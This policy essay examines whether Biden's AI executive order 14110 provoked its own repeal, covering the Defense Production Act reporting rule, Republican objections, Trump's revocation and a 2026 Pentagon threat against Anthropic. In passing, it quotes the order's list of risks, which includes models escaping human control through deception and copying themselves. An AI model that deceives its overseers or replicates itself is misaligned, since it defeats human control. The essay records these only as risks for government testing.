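# Whether Executive Order 14110 Provoked Its Own Repeal

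## What the order required and how it was revoked

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). The order gave federal agencies about 150 tasks, from writing guidelines for testing AI models to speeding up visas for AI researchers. It also required the developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training, security and safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

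People who follow AI policy disagree about why Executive Order 14110 ended so soon. Some argue that Biden brought the repeal on himself with an order that was too broad, relied on an emergency production law and treated AI mainly as a danger, which gave industry and Republicans something to organize against. Others reply that Trump would have cancelled any prominent Biden order on AI, and that this one built expertise and working practices in government that were worth having even briefly. Much of the disagreement depends on what the order contained and how much a revocation undoes.

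### What an executive order is

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, usually to the officials who run the federal government. Richards (2021) explains in *Executive Orders*, a guide from the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of Congress, that neither the Constitution nor any statute defines the term. An order has the force of law only if the president's power to issue it comes from Article II of the Constitution, which makes the president head of the executive branch, or from a statute in which Congress granted that power. The source matters for AI policy because a president can direct agencies under Article II but needs a statute to impose a duty on a private company.

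An executive order stays in effect after the president who signed it leaves office, until a court strikes it down, Congress overrides it or a president revokes it. A successor can revoke one by signing another, for any reason and without consulting anybody, unless Congress has written the order into a statute, as it did with a set of sanctions on Russia. Presidents revoke or restore some orders each time the White House changes party. In April 1992 George H. W. Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling employees that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton revoked that order in February 1993, George W. Bush restored the requirement in February 2001, and Barack Obama revoked it again in January 2009.

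A change of party does not by itself end an executive order, and a new president can change a policy without cancelling it. Ronald Reagan told agencies in 1981 to issue a regulation only if its benefits to society outweighed its costs. Clinton replaced that order but, Richards notes, kept many of its basic features, and George W. Bush amended Clinton's version instead of revoking it. An aide to Bush said of one order in 2008 that future presidents would "have to repeal or live with" it, according to Wilhelm in another paper from the research service.

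Revoking an executive order withdraws its instructions but does not undo what officials did while it was in force. Published reports stay published, contracts run until they expire or the government terminates them, and staff hired under ordinary hiring law keep their jobs until somebody dismisses them. Final regulations are harder to remove because the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how agencies make rules, generally requires an agency to give notice and take public comment before repealing one. The act does not cover the president's own actions, so a president can revoke an order in one line, while an agency may need months or years to repeal a rule.

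Government bodies also differed in whether they depended on the order. The White House AI Council, which Biden created in section 12, had no other legal basis. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which he gave much of the technical work, has its own statute and did not depend on the order. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies for the president, issued a memorandum on how agencies should manage their own use of AI. OMB issued it both to carry out the order and under two acts of Congress, as Harris and Jaikaran (2024) point out in *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress*. The memorandum stayed in force after the order was cancelled, until OMB rewrote it.

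### Eight policy areas and 150 tasks

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Biden set out eight guiding principles in section 2 and then gave each policy area its own section.

| Section | Policy area | One task from the section | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Safety and security | NIST writes guidelines for red-teaming, the practice of attacking a model to find its flaws | 270 days |
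| 5 | Innovation and competition | The National Science Foundation pilots a shared pool of computing power and data for researchers | 90 days |
| 6 | Workers | The Labor Department publishes practices for employers on job loss, pay and monitoring | 180 days |
| 7 | Equity and civil rights | The attorney general reports on AI in sentencing, parole and policing | 365 days |
| 8 | Consumers, patients, passengers and students | The health department sets up a program to track clinical errors that result from AI | 365 days |
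| 9 | Privacy | OMB takes stock of the personal data that agencies buy from brokers | None |
| 10 | The government's own use of AI | OMB issues guidance under which each agency names a chief AI officer | 150 days |
| 11 | Leadership abroad | The Commerce Department plans a worldwide effort on technical standards | 270 days |

Harris and Jaikaran count "more than 100" actions assigned to over 50 federal bodies, while *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, a line-by-line tracker from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), lists 150 distinct requirements. The counts probably differ because Harris and Jaikaran included only tasks with a deliverable and a due date, while the Stanford tracker also includes open-ended ones.

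Most of the deadlines were a year or less, so most had passed before Trump took office. By late January 2024, agencies reported that they had finished every task due in the first 90 days, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. A few deadlines fell after the inauguration. For example, agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation, to finish checking their public data for material that could help someone build a weapon.

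The order covers a wide range of subjects, even for an executive order. Only section 4 deals mainly with dangerous capabilities, and it covers the security of federal data and the screening of synthetic DNA as well as AI models. Other sections address collective bargaining, tenant screening, visas for foreign scientists and AI tools to combat climate change. Biden also wrote that AI policy must fit his administration's "dedication to advancing equity and civil rights". This breadth gave many groups a reason to like the order. But people with no opinion about AI safety could also dislike it for its labor, immigration or civil rights provisions, a risk that a narrower order would not have carried.

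### What fell on companies

Very little of the order bound private firms. In its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, the AGORA database of AI laws and policies classifies the order as applying primarily to government.

Section 4.2 contained the order's only direct duty. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training, security and safety tests (the reporting rule), and anyone with a very large computing cluster had to disclose its location and computing power. The rule covered models trained with more than a set amount of computation (the compute threshold), which most models then in use had not reached.

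Three other provisions could have affected companies later or indirectly. Biden told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who rented their machines to train large models, but these would bind no one until the department made them final. He told officials to write AI security guidelines for operators of critical infrastructure and then take steps toward making them mandatory. He also told agencies that fund life-science research to require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders, which put pressure on suppliers to screen through their customers.

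At least one of the intrusive parts of Biden's order, the cloud provision, extended a policy of Trump's, which makes it hard to see the provision as simply partisan. It built on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, and which already aimed to make cloud companies check who their foreign customers were. Biden based the provision on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks that Obama had declared in 2015.

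The order did not require companies to get a license or government approval before training or releasing a model. Its definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators, such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission. The order only "encouraged" them to consider using powers they already had.

Biden based the reporting rule on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry toward national defense. The act allows the government to make firms fill federal orders ahead of other customers, pay for new productive capacity through loans and purchases, and survey firms about what they make and own. Presidents of both parties have used it for non-military purposes, including Trump for ventilators in 2020 and Biden for infant formula in 2022. In the AI order, Biden used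 only the power to demand information. The DPA was attractive because it let the president place a duty on companies without waiting for Congress to pass an AI law. But it is debatable whether Congress meant the act to be used to oversee a new technology, and opponents could object to the choice of statute even if they accepted the reporting itself.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with one line in Executive Order 14148, published in the Federal Register (2025) as "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions". The 2025 order revokes 67 of Biden's executive orders and 11 of his memoranda, which matches the total of 78 that Trump gave that March in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*. The list is in date order, and the AI order is item (ggg), between an order on COVID-19 vaccination rules for federal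 workers and an order on sanctions in the West Bank.

An order's place on this list is weak evidence of any particular hostility to it. Six of the items are orders from Biden's last weeks that settle who runs a department or office when its head is absent, and it's hard to imagine a backlash against those. Trump justified the list as a whole, citing "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and naming diversity programs, the border and climate policy, but not AI. The AI order has a thin link to the complaint about diversity programs, since Biden had tied it to his equity order of February 2023, which is item (bbb) on the same list. Nothing in the text of Executive Order 14148 shows that Trump had this link in mind.

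Trump gave his reasons concerning AI three days later, on 23 January, when he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas" and for the removal of policies that act as "barriers to American AI innovation". He was objecting to the content of Biden's policy, both its equity provisions and regulation in general. Trump did not mention the DPA or the reporting rule in either order. This is some evidence against the view that Biden's use of an emergency law was the decisive reason for the repeal, though presidents do not state all their motives in legal texts.

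Executive Order 14179 is two pages long and mostly deals with what agencies had done under the revoked Executive Order 14110, because revoking that order did not undo their work. Trump told his advisers for science and technology, for AI and cryptocurrency, and for national security to review those actions and identify any that might hinder American dominance in AI. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind the actions identified, or propose doing so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If an agency could not finish that immediately, it was to grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allowed. OMB had 60 days to revise its March 2024 memorandum and a later one, and the advisers had 180 days to write an AI action plan. The order also let agencies keep actions that passed the review, since Trump did not tell them to drop an action merely because Biden had asked for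 it.

Accounts of the revocation often confuse the two orders. The OECD's policy database (2026) lists Executive Order 14179 as the one that revoked Biden's order and dates it to 20 January. Trump's wording makes the mistake easy, since the opening section of Executive Order 14179 states that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies". But the same order treats the revocation of Biden's order as already done, and a note to the United States Code, which Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* reproduces, attributes it to section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148. The distinction has some bearing on causes, because Trump first ended Biden's AI policy as one item in a broad set of revocations and gave it individual attention afterwards.

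### Three claims and the evidence for them

The charge that Biden's order provoked its own repeal contains two claims: that the order created opposition that would not otherwise have existed, and that this opposition changed the outcome. The defense of the order is that what it built outweighed its drawbacks.

The order could have made enemies who had no effect on the outcome. If Trump would have put any well-known Biden order on AI on his list of revocations, he would have revoked this one even without their opposition. But "outcome" could mean the revocation itself, the policy that followed, or the standing of AI safety among Republicans for years afterwards. Even if the order was certain to be revoked in January 2025, it might still have made its subject more contentious for whoever took it up next.

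Testing each claim means comparing what happened with what would have happened under no order, or under a narrower one, such as the safety and security section alone or the whole text without the Defense Production Act. The comparison with a narrower order is usually more informative. Neither alternative happened, so the evidence has to be indirect.

Timing is the simplest kind of evidence. If critics organized only after the order was issued in October 2023, and objected to particular provisions, that supports the claim that the order provoked its own repeal. If the same people were already fighting AI regulation in general, the order only gave them a new target. Timing can easily mislead, though, because concern about AI was rising throughout 2023 and a presidential election was approaching, so opposition would probably have grown in those months even without the order.

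Stated reasons for opposing the order help show whether it provoked its own repeal when they are specific. A complaint about the Defense Production Act suggests that an order without it would have met less resistance, but a complaint that would fit any Biden policy does not. Reasons critics gave before the revocation, when they were deciding what to attack, deserve more weight than reasons officials gave later.

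The most direct evidence on whether the opposition mattered is how Trump treated comparable orders. If he also cancelled Biden's narrow and uncontroversial technology orders, this order's breadth and framing probably made little difference. If he kept them, something about this order led him to treat it differently.

People who object to government testing of AI models on principle should object even when their own side proposes it. In June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing before release, as NHPR reported in *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). If the critics of 2023 accepted that order, they had objected more to Biden, or to compulsion, than to testing. The comparison is imperfect because a request is milder than a legal duty and the models of 2026 were far more capable.

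Whether the order was worth issuing depends partly on the other two answers. If it provoked no opposition that mattered, it took little more than the time of the officials who carried it out, and modest benefits would justify it. If it turned a party against AI safety for several years, the benefits would have to be large. Benefits count only to the extent that they outlasted the revocation or did some good before it, and only if agencies would not have produced them anyway under existing statutes.

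## The reporting rule under the Defense Production Act

The reporting rule in section 4.2 was the part of Executive Order 14110 that opponents called illegal. It applied to a handful of companies and required them only to provide information. But Biden based it on the Defense Production Act (DPA), which gave critics a legal argument to add to their political ones.

### Who had to report, and on what

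Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to begin collecting information from developers of the most powerful AI models and owners of the largest computing clusters. In the text published in the Federal Register, he called the models "dual-use foundation models" and defined them as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model also had to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it did. Biden's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards against misuse.

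A developer cannot know before training whether a model will be dangerous, so Biden also set thresholds that a company could check in advance. Until the department set its own thresholds, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that California legislators later borrowed for their AI safety bills. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, presumably because a small specialist model might still help somebody design a pathogen. Companies also had to report a computing cluster if it could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, sat in a single data center and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

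A cluster at the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model reportable. Real clusters run well below their maximum, so the job would take some weeks. The cluster threshold therefore covered owners who could train a reportable model fairly quickly, whether or not they had announced a plan to. At maximum speed, the same cluster would pass the biological threshold in about 17 minutes, so that part of the rule might have applied to university laboratories and biotechnology firms as well as the largest AI companies.

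Developers had to describe any training they were doing or planning and how they protected it from attack. They had to state who owned and held the model's weights (the parameters that in effect make up the model) and how they guarded them. They also had to report the results of red-team tests and what they had done about any problems. Until NIST published its testing guidelines, this meant any tests they had run relating to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing "real or virtual events" and a model's ability to copy itself. Cluster owners only had to report the cluster's location and computing power.

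The duty could apply before training began, because it also covered companies "demonstrating an intent to develop" such a model. But section 4.2 did not require anyone to hand over a model's weights or let officials test it.

### One survey and a draft regulation

The power Biden used comes from Title VII, the DPA's general provisions. It allows the president to obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary or appropriate to administer the act. The president can expressly use it to study whether American industry can support national defense.

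Presidents have delegated this power to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveys industries about their staff, suppliers, finances and research. The act requires the bureau to keep the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. It also makes refusal to comply a crime.

On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its account in the Federal Register (2024). Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology, told Congress in March that he had heard of requests to some companies in mid-December. Both accounts could be right if officials made informal inquiries before the survey.

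In September 2024 the bureau proposed a regulation that would have made the survey a recurring requirement. Each quarter, a company would have to notify the bureau if it was conducting a training run or acquiring a computing cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. A company whose activity had stopped would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting.

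| | Order, October 2023 | Proposed regulation, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Most models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10^20 operations per second, connections above 100 gigabits per second, in one data center | 10^20 operations per second, connections above 300 gigabits per second |
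| Frequency | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |

The bureau estimated that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them well-resourced technology firms, and said the model threshold was higher than the computation used to train "all or virtually all models in use". It put the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. Split among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one employee, which is trivial for a company that can train a model of this size. The estimate does not cover the risk of a leak, which worried companies and politicians more than the paperwork did.

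The draft also gave companies some reason to fear that the demands would grow. Besides the three subjects in Biden's order, the bureau proposed to ask for "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. It attributed this fourth subject to section 4.2 of the order, which does not include it.

Another objection was to the use of computing power thresholds to decide which models to cover. Omaar (2024) raised it in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Computing power is a rough proxy for danger, since a small model can be harmful and a large one harmless, but a company can estimate it before training starts.

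The bureau stopped taking comments on 11 October 2024, less than a month before the presidential election, and had not finalized the regulation when Trump revoked the order. Companies had faced only the survey of January 2024, which the bureau called a "pilot survey" in its press release *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The argument over the DPA was therefore mostly about what the government might do with its power later.

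### The objections, from November 2023 to February 2024

Complaints about the use of the DPA began within four days of Biden signing the order. On 3 November 2023, Gary Schmitt of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, published an article on the "use and abuse" of the act. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, criticized the order more generally as red tape. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a conservative group in the network built by the Koch brothers, requested government records about the use of the DPA and sued to obtain them.

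Republicans in Congress took up the complaint in December. Axios reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, told administration officials at a hearing that the reporting rule "moves us into a permission based approval process". Saif Khan, an adviser at the Commerce Department, replied that "it's really just an information gathering exercise". Khan was right about the text, which gave officials no power to approve or refuse anything. McMorris Rodgers's worry makes more sense as a prediction that reporting would lead to licensing.

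She also complained that Biden was inconsistent, because he had used the DPA for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for semiconductor factories. Since permits also have little to do with wartime production, she was objecting at least partly to Biden's priorities, not only to stretching the act.

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican who worked on AI legislation, made a narrower objection that month. He told reporters that people should look at what the act "was designed for in the first place", and that he did not doubt Biden's intentions, but "we'd like to do this with legislation". Senators Ted Cruz and John Thune also criticized the use of the act. Rounds's comment is some of the best evidence that using the act lost Biden support, since he seemed open to the policy but disliked Biden's use of the act to carry it out.

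In February 2024 the attorneys general of 20 states wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, to argue that the rule had no legal basis. They said the order was "about regulating technological development, not about encouraging the production of anything". They called the reporting an "opaque and undemocratic process" and warned that it would discourage development and entrench large incumbents. The warning about incumbents was weak because the rule applied to at most 15 companies and exempted every smaller one, though it would have been stronger if the government had later lowered the thresholds.

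In early December 2023, Trump promised to cancel the order, before the attorneys general wrote their letter and before Congress held a hearing on the DPA question. The letter and hearing cannot have prompted his promise, though they may have made it harder to drop.

### "White House Overreach on AI"

A House subcommittee on technology heard the fullest case against the rule on 21 March 2024. Its chair, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, called Biden's use of the DPA "executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal", according to the transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024). She argued that the country was not at war and that AI, unlike a wartime shortage, would never go away, so the president's new power had no natural end. She also feared that Chinese hackers would steal what companies reported, and pointed out that the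 Commerce Department had failed to protect Raimondo's email account the year before.

The concern about hacking was serious. A central list of the country's largest AI clusters, with locations, would be useful to a foreign government planning an attack. The bureau later acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. But this is a reason to protect the data well, and a statute requiring the same reports would have created the same risk.

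Mace also praised the order's provisions to strengthen the government's AI workforce and help agencies buy from private AI companies. The order's breadth, usually considered a weakness, won a little approval from a critic who could distinguish the parts she liked from the part she thought unlawful. An order limited to section 4 would still have drawn her main objection, without including the provisions she praised.

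Three of the four witnesses opposed the rule. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said that Biden had turned a law meant to encourage production into one that would curtail it. But removing the DPA from the order would not have satisfied him. He also objected to the order's language on algorithmic discrimination and to treating AI services as "guilty until proven innocent", and he asked Congress for a light-touch national policy that would override state AI laws.

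Chilson complained that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order and required 136 separate products from agencies. He also said its definition of AI was so broad that it covered everyday software. Biden had taken that definition word for word from a federal statute, and the reporting requirement in section 4.2 depended instead on the much narrower definition of a dual-use model. Chilson's stronger point was that agencies would apply the broad definition elsewhere, in fields such as health care, and so regulate ordinary programs.

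Some critics described a harsher rule than the one Biden had written. Mace said that companies would have to share the "crown jewel secrets" of their systems with the department "on a daily basis". The order did not require companies to hand over models or their code, and the bureau later proposed quarterly reports. In written testimony for *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), on behalf of the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston stated that developers would have to submit to red-teaming run by the government. The order required developers to report the results of tests, using NIST guidelines once those existed. Critics were partly opposing a licensing system that they expected to come next, and more careful drafting would probably not have calmed people who already read the order this way.

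Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat, answered that somebody had to act. He noted that this Congress had passed only 31 laws, about half of them to name post offices, and that none of the 28 AI bills before it had become law. He also read out praise for the order from witnesses Republicans had invited to an earlier hearing, one of whom had called the order and OMB's guidance "important steps". The harsher tone in March may only reflect whom the majority chose to invite.

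### Production or regulation

Chilson argued that the DPA exists to protect the supply of goods and services for national defense, and that the United States had no shortage of AI. Even if there had been a shortage, Chilson argued, making companies write reports would not produce more AI. Chilson also argued that a president could not use an old statute to act while Congress was still debating what to do.

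The first two steps are persuasive against the parts of the DPA that let the government direct contracts or pay for factories, but weaker against the power Biden used. The act allows officials to study an industry to learn whether it can support national defense, and they do not need to establish a shortage first. When a subcommittee member asked whether presidents had ever used the act to extract information instead of encouraging production, Thierer and Chilson said they knew of no earlier case. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had been running mandatory surveys under the act for years. Biden's order differed in its subject and in its plan to make the reports continuous.

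Mehra (2025), a law student, made a more careful version of the argument in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University. Mehra conceded that the information power is broad and would seem to give the president "significant discretion". But the act ties that discretion to its own enforcement and administration, so the information must serve the act's purpose of securing goods and services for national defense. The act's definition of national defense includes military and energy production, homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, but not bias, job losses or the labeling of AI content.

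Mehra also pointed to *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 decision on one of Clinton's orders, in which a federal appeals court looked for a clear link between what the president required and the purposes of the statute he cited. On this reading, Biden wanted the reports mainly to prepare for future regulation, which is not one of the DPA's purposes.

The Commerce Department argued in the proposed regulation that makers of military vehicles, signals equipment and cybersecurity software already use AI and will need the most capable models to keep up with foreign rivals. The government therefore has to know, the department said, how many American companies can build such models, whether the models are reliable enough for tasks where an accident could kill someone, and whether an enemy could sabotage them. Test results on biological weapons and cyberattacks would show what adversaries might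 do with the same technology, so that defense industries could prepare.

This argument is reasonable for a survey but less convincing for quarterly reports with no end date. The department weakened it when the bureau's press release described the information as vital for ensuring that AI models "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", a reason a regulator might have given. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the only witness in March who defended the order, also argued more from necessity than from the statute. She told Mace that Biden had invoked the DPA "in absence of congressional action" and that the problem would disappear if Congress legislated.

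The rest of the order made the rule harder to defend. Mehra built the case against section 4.2 partly on statements about discrimination, disinformation and workers from the opening sections, where Biden set out the aims of the whole order. In section 4.2 itself, he mentioned national defense and critical infrastructure. A short order on security alone would have given a court or a critic much less evidence that Biden wanted the reports for some other purpose.

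Mehra's brief suggests that courts would probably defer to Trump if he used the DPA to make AI companies disclose security vulnerabilities in order to guard against foreign adversaries. It adds conditions, including a specific threat and a clear link to defense needs, and it criticizes Biden's computing thresholds as a burden on American firms. Even so, a compulsory reporting rule could have met the brief's conditions if Biden had framed it more narrowly.

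### No ruling from a court or Congress

No court appears to have ruled on the reporting rule, and Congress appears to have passed nothing against it. Americans for Prosperity Foundation sued to obtain documents, not to have the rule struck down. In January 2025, Mehra still described a court challenge as a possibility. Trump then revoked the order on which the proposed regulation rested, which removed most of the reason to sue.

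The companies with the clearest right to sue had little to gain from suing, because they faced only a confidential survey and a modest amount of work. Several, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already promised the White House in July 2023 to be more open about the safety of their models. They may also have wanted good relations with the government. Their decision not to sue is therefore weak evidence that the rule was lawful, but it does suggest that they could tolerate it.

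Mehra thought a court might apply the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. Compliance costs could have been high enough to matter, according to the brief, which gives no figures, but the bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year suggests they would not have been. The precedent would have been a stronger ground for applying the doctrine. Chilson warned that Biden's order contained "no limiting principle", and if the government can demand continuous safety reports from AI companies because their products might matter to defense, it could do the same in many other industries.

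Biden could have asked companies for the same information voluntarily. Most of them had already made promises of that kind, so the government might have received much of what the survey gave it. But it could not have compelled a company that refused, or a newcomer that had promised nothing. The attorneys general would have had no statute to accuse Biden of abusing, and Rounds would have had less to object to. Thierer and Huddleston would still have opposed the order, since they disliked its whole approach to technology. Using the DPA probably added a few opponents and gave the existing ones a better argument.

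### The threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 a Republican administration threatened to use the same law against an AI company. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had a military contract that prohibited the use of Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and officials told Amodei that the Pentagon might invoke the DPA if Anthropic did not accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported the warning, citing unnamed people familiar with the meeting.

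This would have been a far more aggressive use of the act than Biden's. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth was probably threatening to use Title I, which lets the government control how companies distribute their products and force them to accept contracts. He might have demanded Claude without the contractual limits, or gone further by requiring Anthropic to retrain the model without its safety restrictions. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* called both possibilities "without precedent under the history of the DPA".

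Biden's order played a small part in this dispute. Rozenshtein observed that the order made it harder for Anthropic to argue that the DPA does not cover AI at all. The precedent critics had warned about in 2024 was therefore of some use to the other party two years later. But it did not settle the separate and much harder legal question of whether the government could compel a company to supply a product it does not sell.

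Hegseth never carried out the threat. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped it and instead labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk. The episode can still show whether the earlier critics objected to the law or to the president who used it.

Huddleston and several other critics pass this test, which shows that their objection to the DPA was sincere. In 2024 Huddleston warned supporters of Biden's policy that presidents who didn't share their views could use the power too. In 2026 she criticized the Pentagon's threat, and the Cato Institute's *Expert Available* (2026), a notice offering her for interviews, called it an overstep by the executive branch. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Pentagon to Anthropic* (2026) also condemned the threat. Mehra was even-handed before the dispute began, and counted Trump's 2020 order to keep meat-processing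 plants open among the improper uses of the act. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* urged Congress to reconsider the act because presidents had stretched it in two unrelated fields.

The evidence about elected Republicans is thinner and less flattering. Rozenshtein noted the irony that Republicans had called Biden's reporting requirements overreach, while Hegseth was now threatening something much more coercive. That is a fair criticism of the administration, but it does not show what Mace, Rounds or the attorneys general thought of the threat, and McMorris Rodgers had left Congress by then.

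Democrats protested this time. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Congress had not passed the act to give Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). A Democrat could defend Biden's rule and oppose Hegseth's threat without contradiction, because asking a company about its product is different from forcing the company to change it. Objecting to Biden's survey while accepting compulsion by the Pentagon is harder to justify.

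Republicans have generally wanted to keep the DPA. Trump used it to increase mineral production in 2025 and to support natural gas in 2026, while some members of Congress had opposed Biden's use of it for clean energy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). On 15 April 2026, seven weeks after the threat to Anthropic, the House Committee on Financial Services voted 41 to 0 for a bill to extend the act by five years. The bill would let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

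The unanimous vote shows that Republicans on the committee were willing to restrict a president of their own party, at least on paper. But the limit is loose, because national emergencies can last for many years, as the one behind the AI order's cloud provision had.

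## Trump's promise to cancel the order

On 2 December 2023, 33 days after Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Trump promised to cancel it. His stated reason, that the government was using AI to censor Americans, had little to do with the Defense Production Act (DPA) or the burden on companies. Republicans gave different reasons when they put the promise in their party platform seven months later. This change helps separate Trump's original decision from the arguments that the order's critics added afterwards.

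### The rally in Cedar Rapids

Six weeks before the Iowa caucuses, Trump spoke to close to 1,000 people in a college gymnasium in Cedar Rapids (Barton, 2023, *Trump jump-starts Iowa caucus turnout effort, blasts Biden in Cedar Rapids*). He mainly argued that Biden, not he, threatened American democracy, and his campaign handed out signs reading "Biden Attacks Democracy" (CNN, 2023).

Trump turned to AI about 14 minutes into a speech that lasted an hour and a quarter. According to the transcript, Roll Call's *Speech* (2023), he had just accused Democrats of wanting to control people's speech, social media, cars, dishwashers and home heating. He then said that Biden's homeland security secretary had admitted "just this week" to "weaponizing artificial intelligence to target American citizens for political speech". Trump responded with a promise, "I will cancel Biden's artificial intelligence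 executive order", and in the same sentence promised to ban the use of AI to censor citizens "on day one", as quoted in The Post Millennial's *Trump vows to protect free speech by revoking Biden’s executive order*. His wording leaves it unclear whether "day one" applied to the cancellation as well as the ban, but he did revoke the order on his first day.

The promise attracted little attention. Conservative outlets reported it, but Barton and CNN left it out of their accounts of the rally. The supporters Barton interviewed talked about trade, oil drilling, critical race theory and Ukraine. Trump was probably not answering a demand from voters. He presented the order as another example of government interference in people's lives.

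### What the Homeland Security secretary had said

The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, had given an interview that Tuesday, 28 November, at a conference in Washington run by the news site Axios. He talked mostly about law enforcement. Border officers were using AI to spot unusual traffic patterns. Rascon, reporting for MeriTalk, quoted him on a truck that the software had flagged in 1.4 seconds and that held about 75 kilograms of narcotics. Axios' *Mayorkas* (2023) reported that investigators were also using AI to picture how missing children might look years later.

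Neither of these reports contains the admission Trump described, nor does a third, Defense One's *DHS aims to lead in fight against ‘adversarial’ AI* (2023). The closest remark in them is about disinformation, which Mayorkas listed with biological weapons among the AI risks his department was trying to reduce. He also wanted the public to learn more about misinformation. He may have said something else that week, but three reporters are unlikely to have missed a cabinet member admitting to political surveillance.

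Many Republicans already associated the department's work on disinformation with censorship. One of its agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), had passed on reports of false posts to social media companies. In July 2023 a federal judge in Louisiana restricted such contacts in *Missouri v. Biden*. The Supreme Court overturned the injunction a year later because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. In August 2023 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee (2023) wrote to Mayorkas that CISA had flagged speech by Americans that the First Amendment protects.

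Some conservatives had extended this complaint to AI before Biden signed the order. On 14 September 2023 the department promised to use AI only in ways consistent with the Constitution. Five days later, NewsBusters' *Mayorkas Issues ‘Pinky Promise’ to Not Weaponize AI Against Americans* (2023) argued that the department's record on censorship made the promise hard to trust. The Senate Commerce Committee also warned, in a document on CISA, that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" were turning from social media to AI.

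The order gave Trump's charge little support. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024) pointed out that the order did not deal with social media moderation, apart from asking for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content. The order did give Mayorkas's department a long list of tasks, which may be why Trump connected the two. But he was complaining about a department and a practice that both existed before the order, so a narrower order would not have addressed his complaint. If Biden had signed no order, Trump would have had nothing to cancel, but he would probably still have attacked AI censorship.

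### From the rally to the platform

A committee of the Republican National Committee (RNC) approved a party platform containing the promise on 8 July 2024. Delegates to the national convention formally adopted the platform on 15 July, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024* (2024). TIME gave the date of adoption as 8 June, apparently a mistake for 8 July. The platform was the party's first new one since 2016, and so its first since ChatGPT made AI a prominent political subject.

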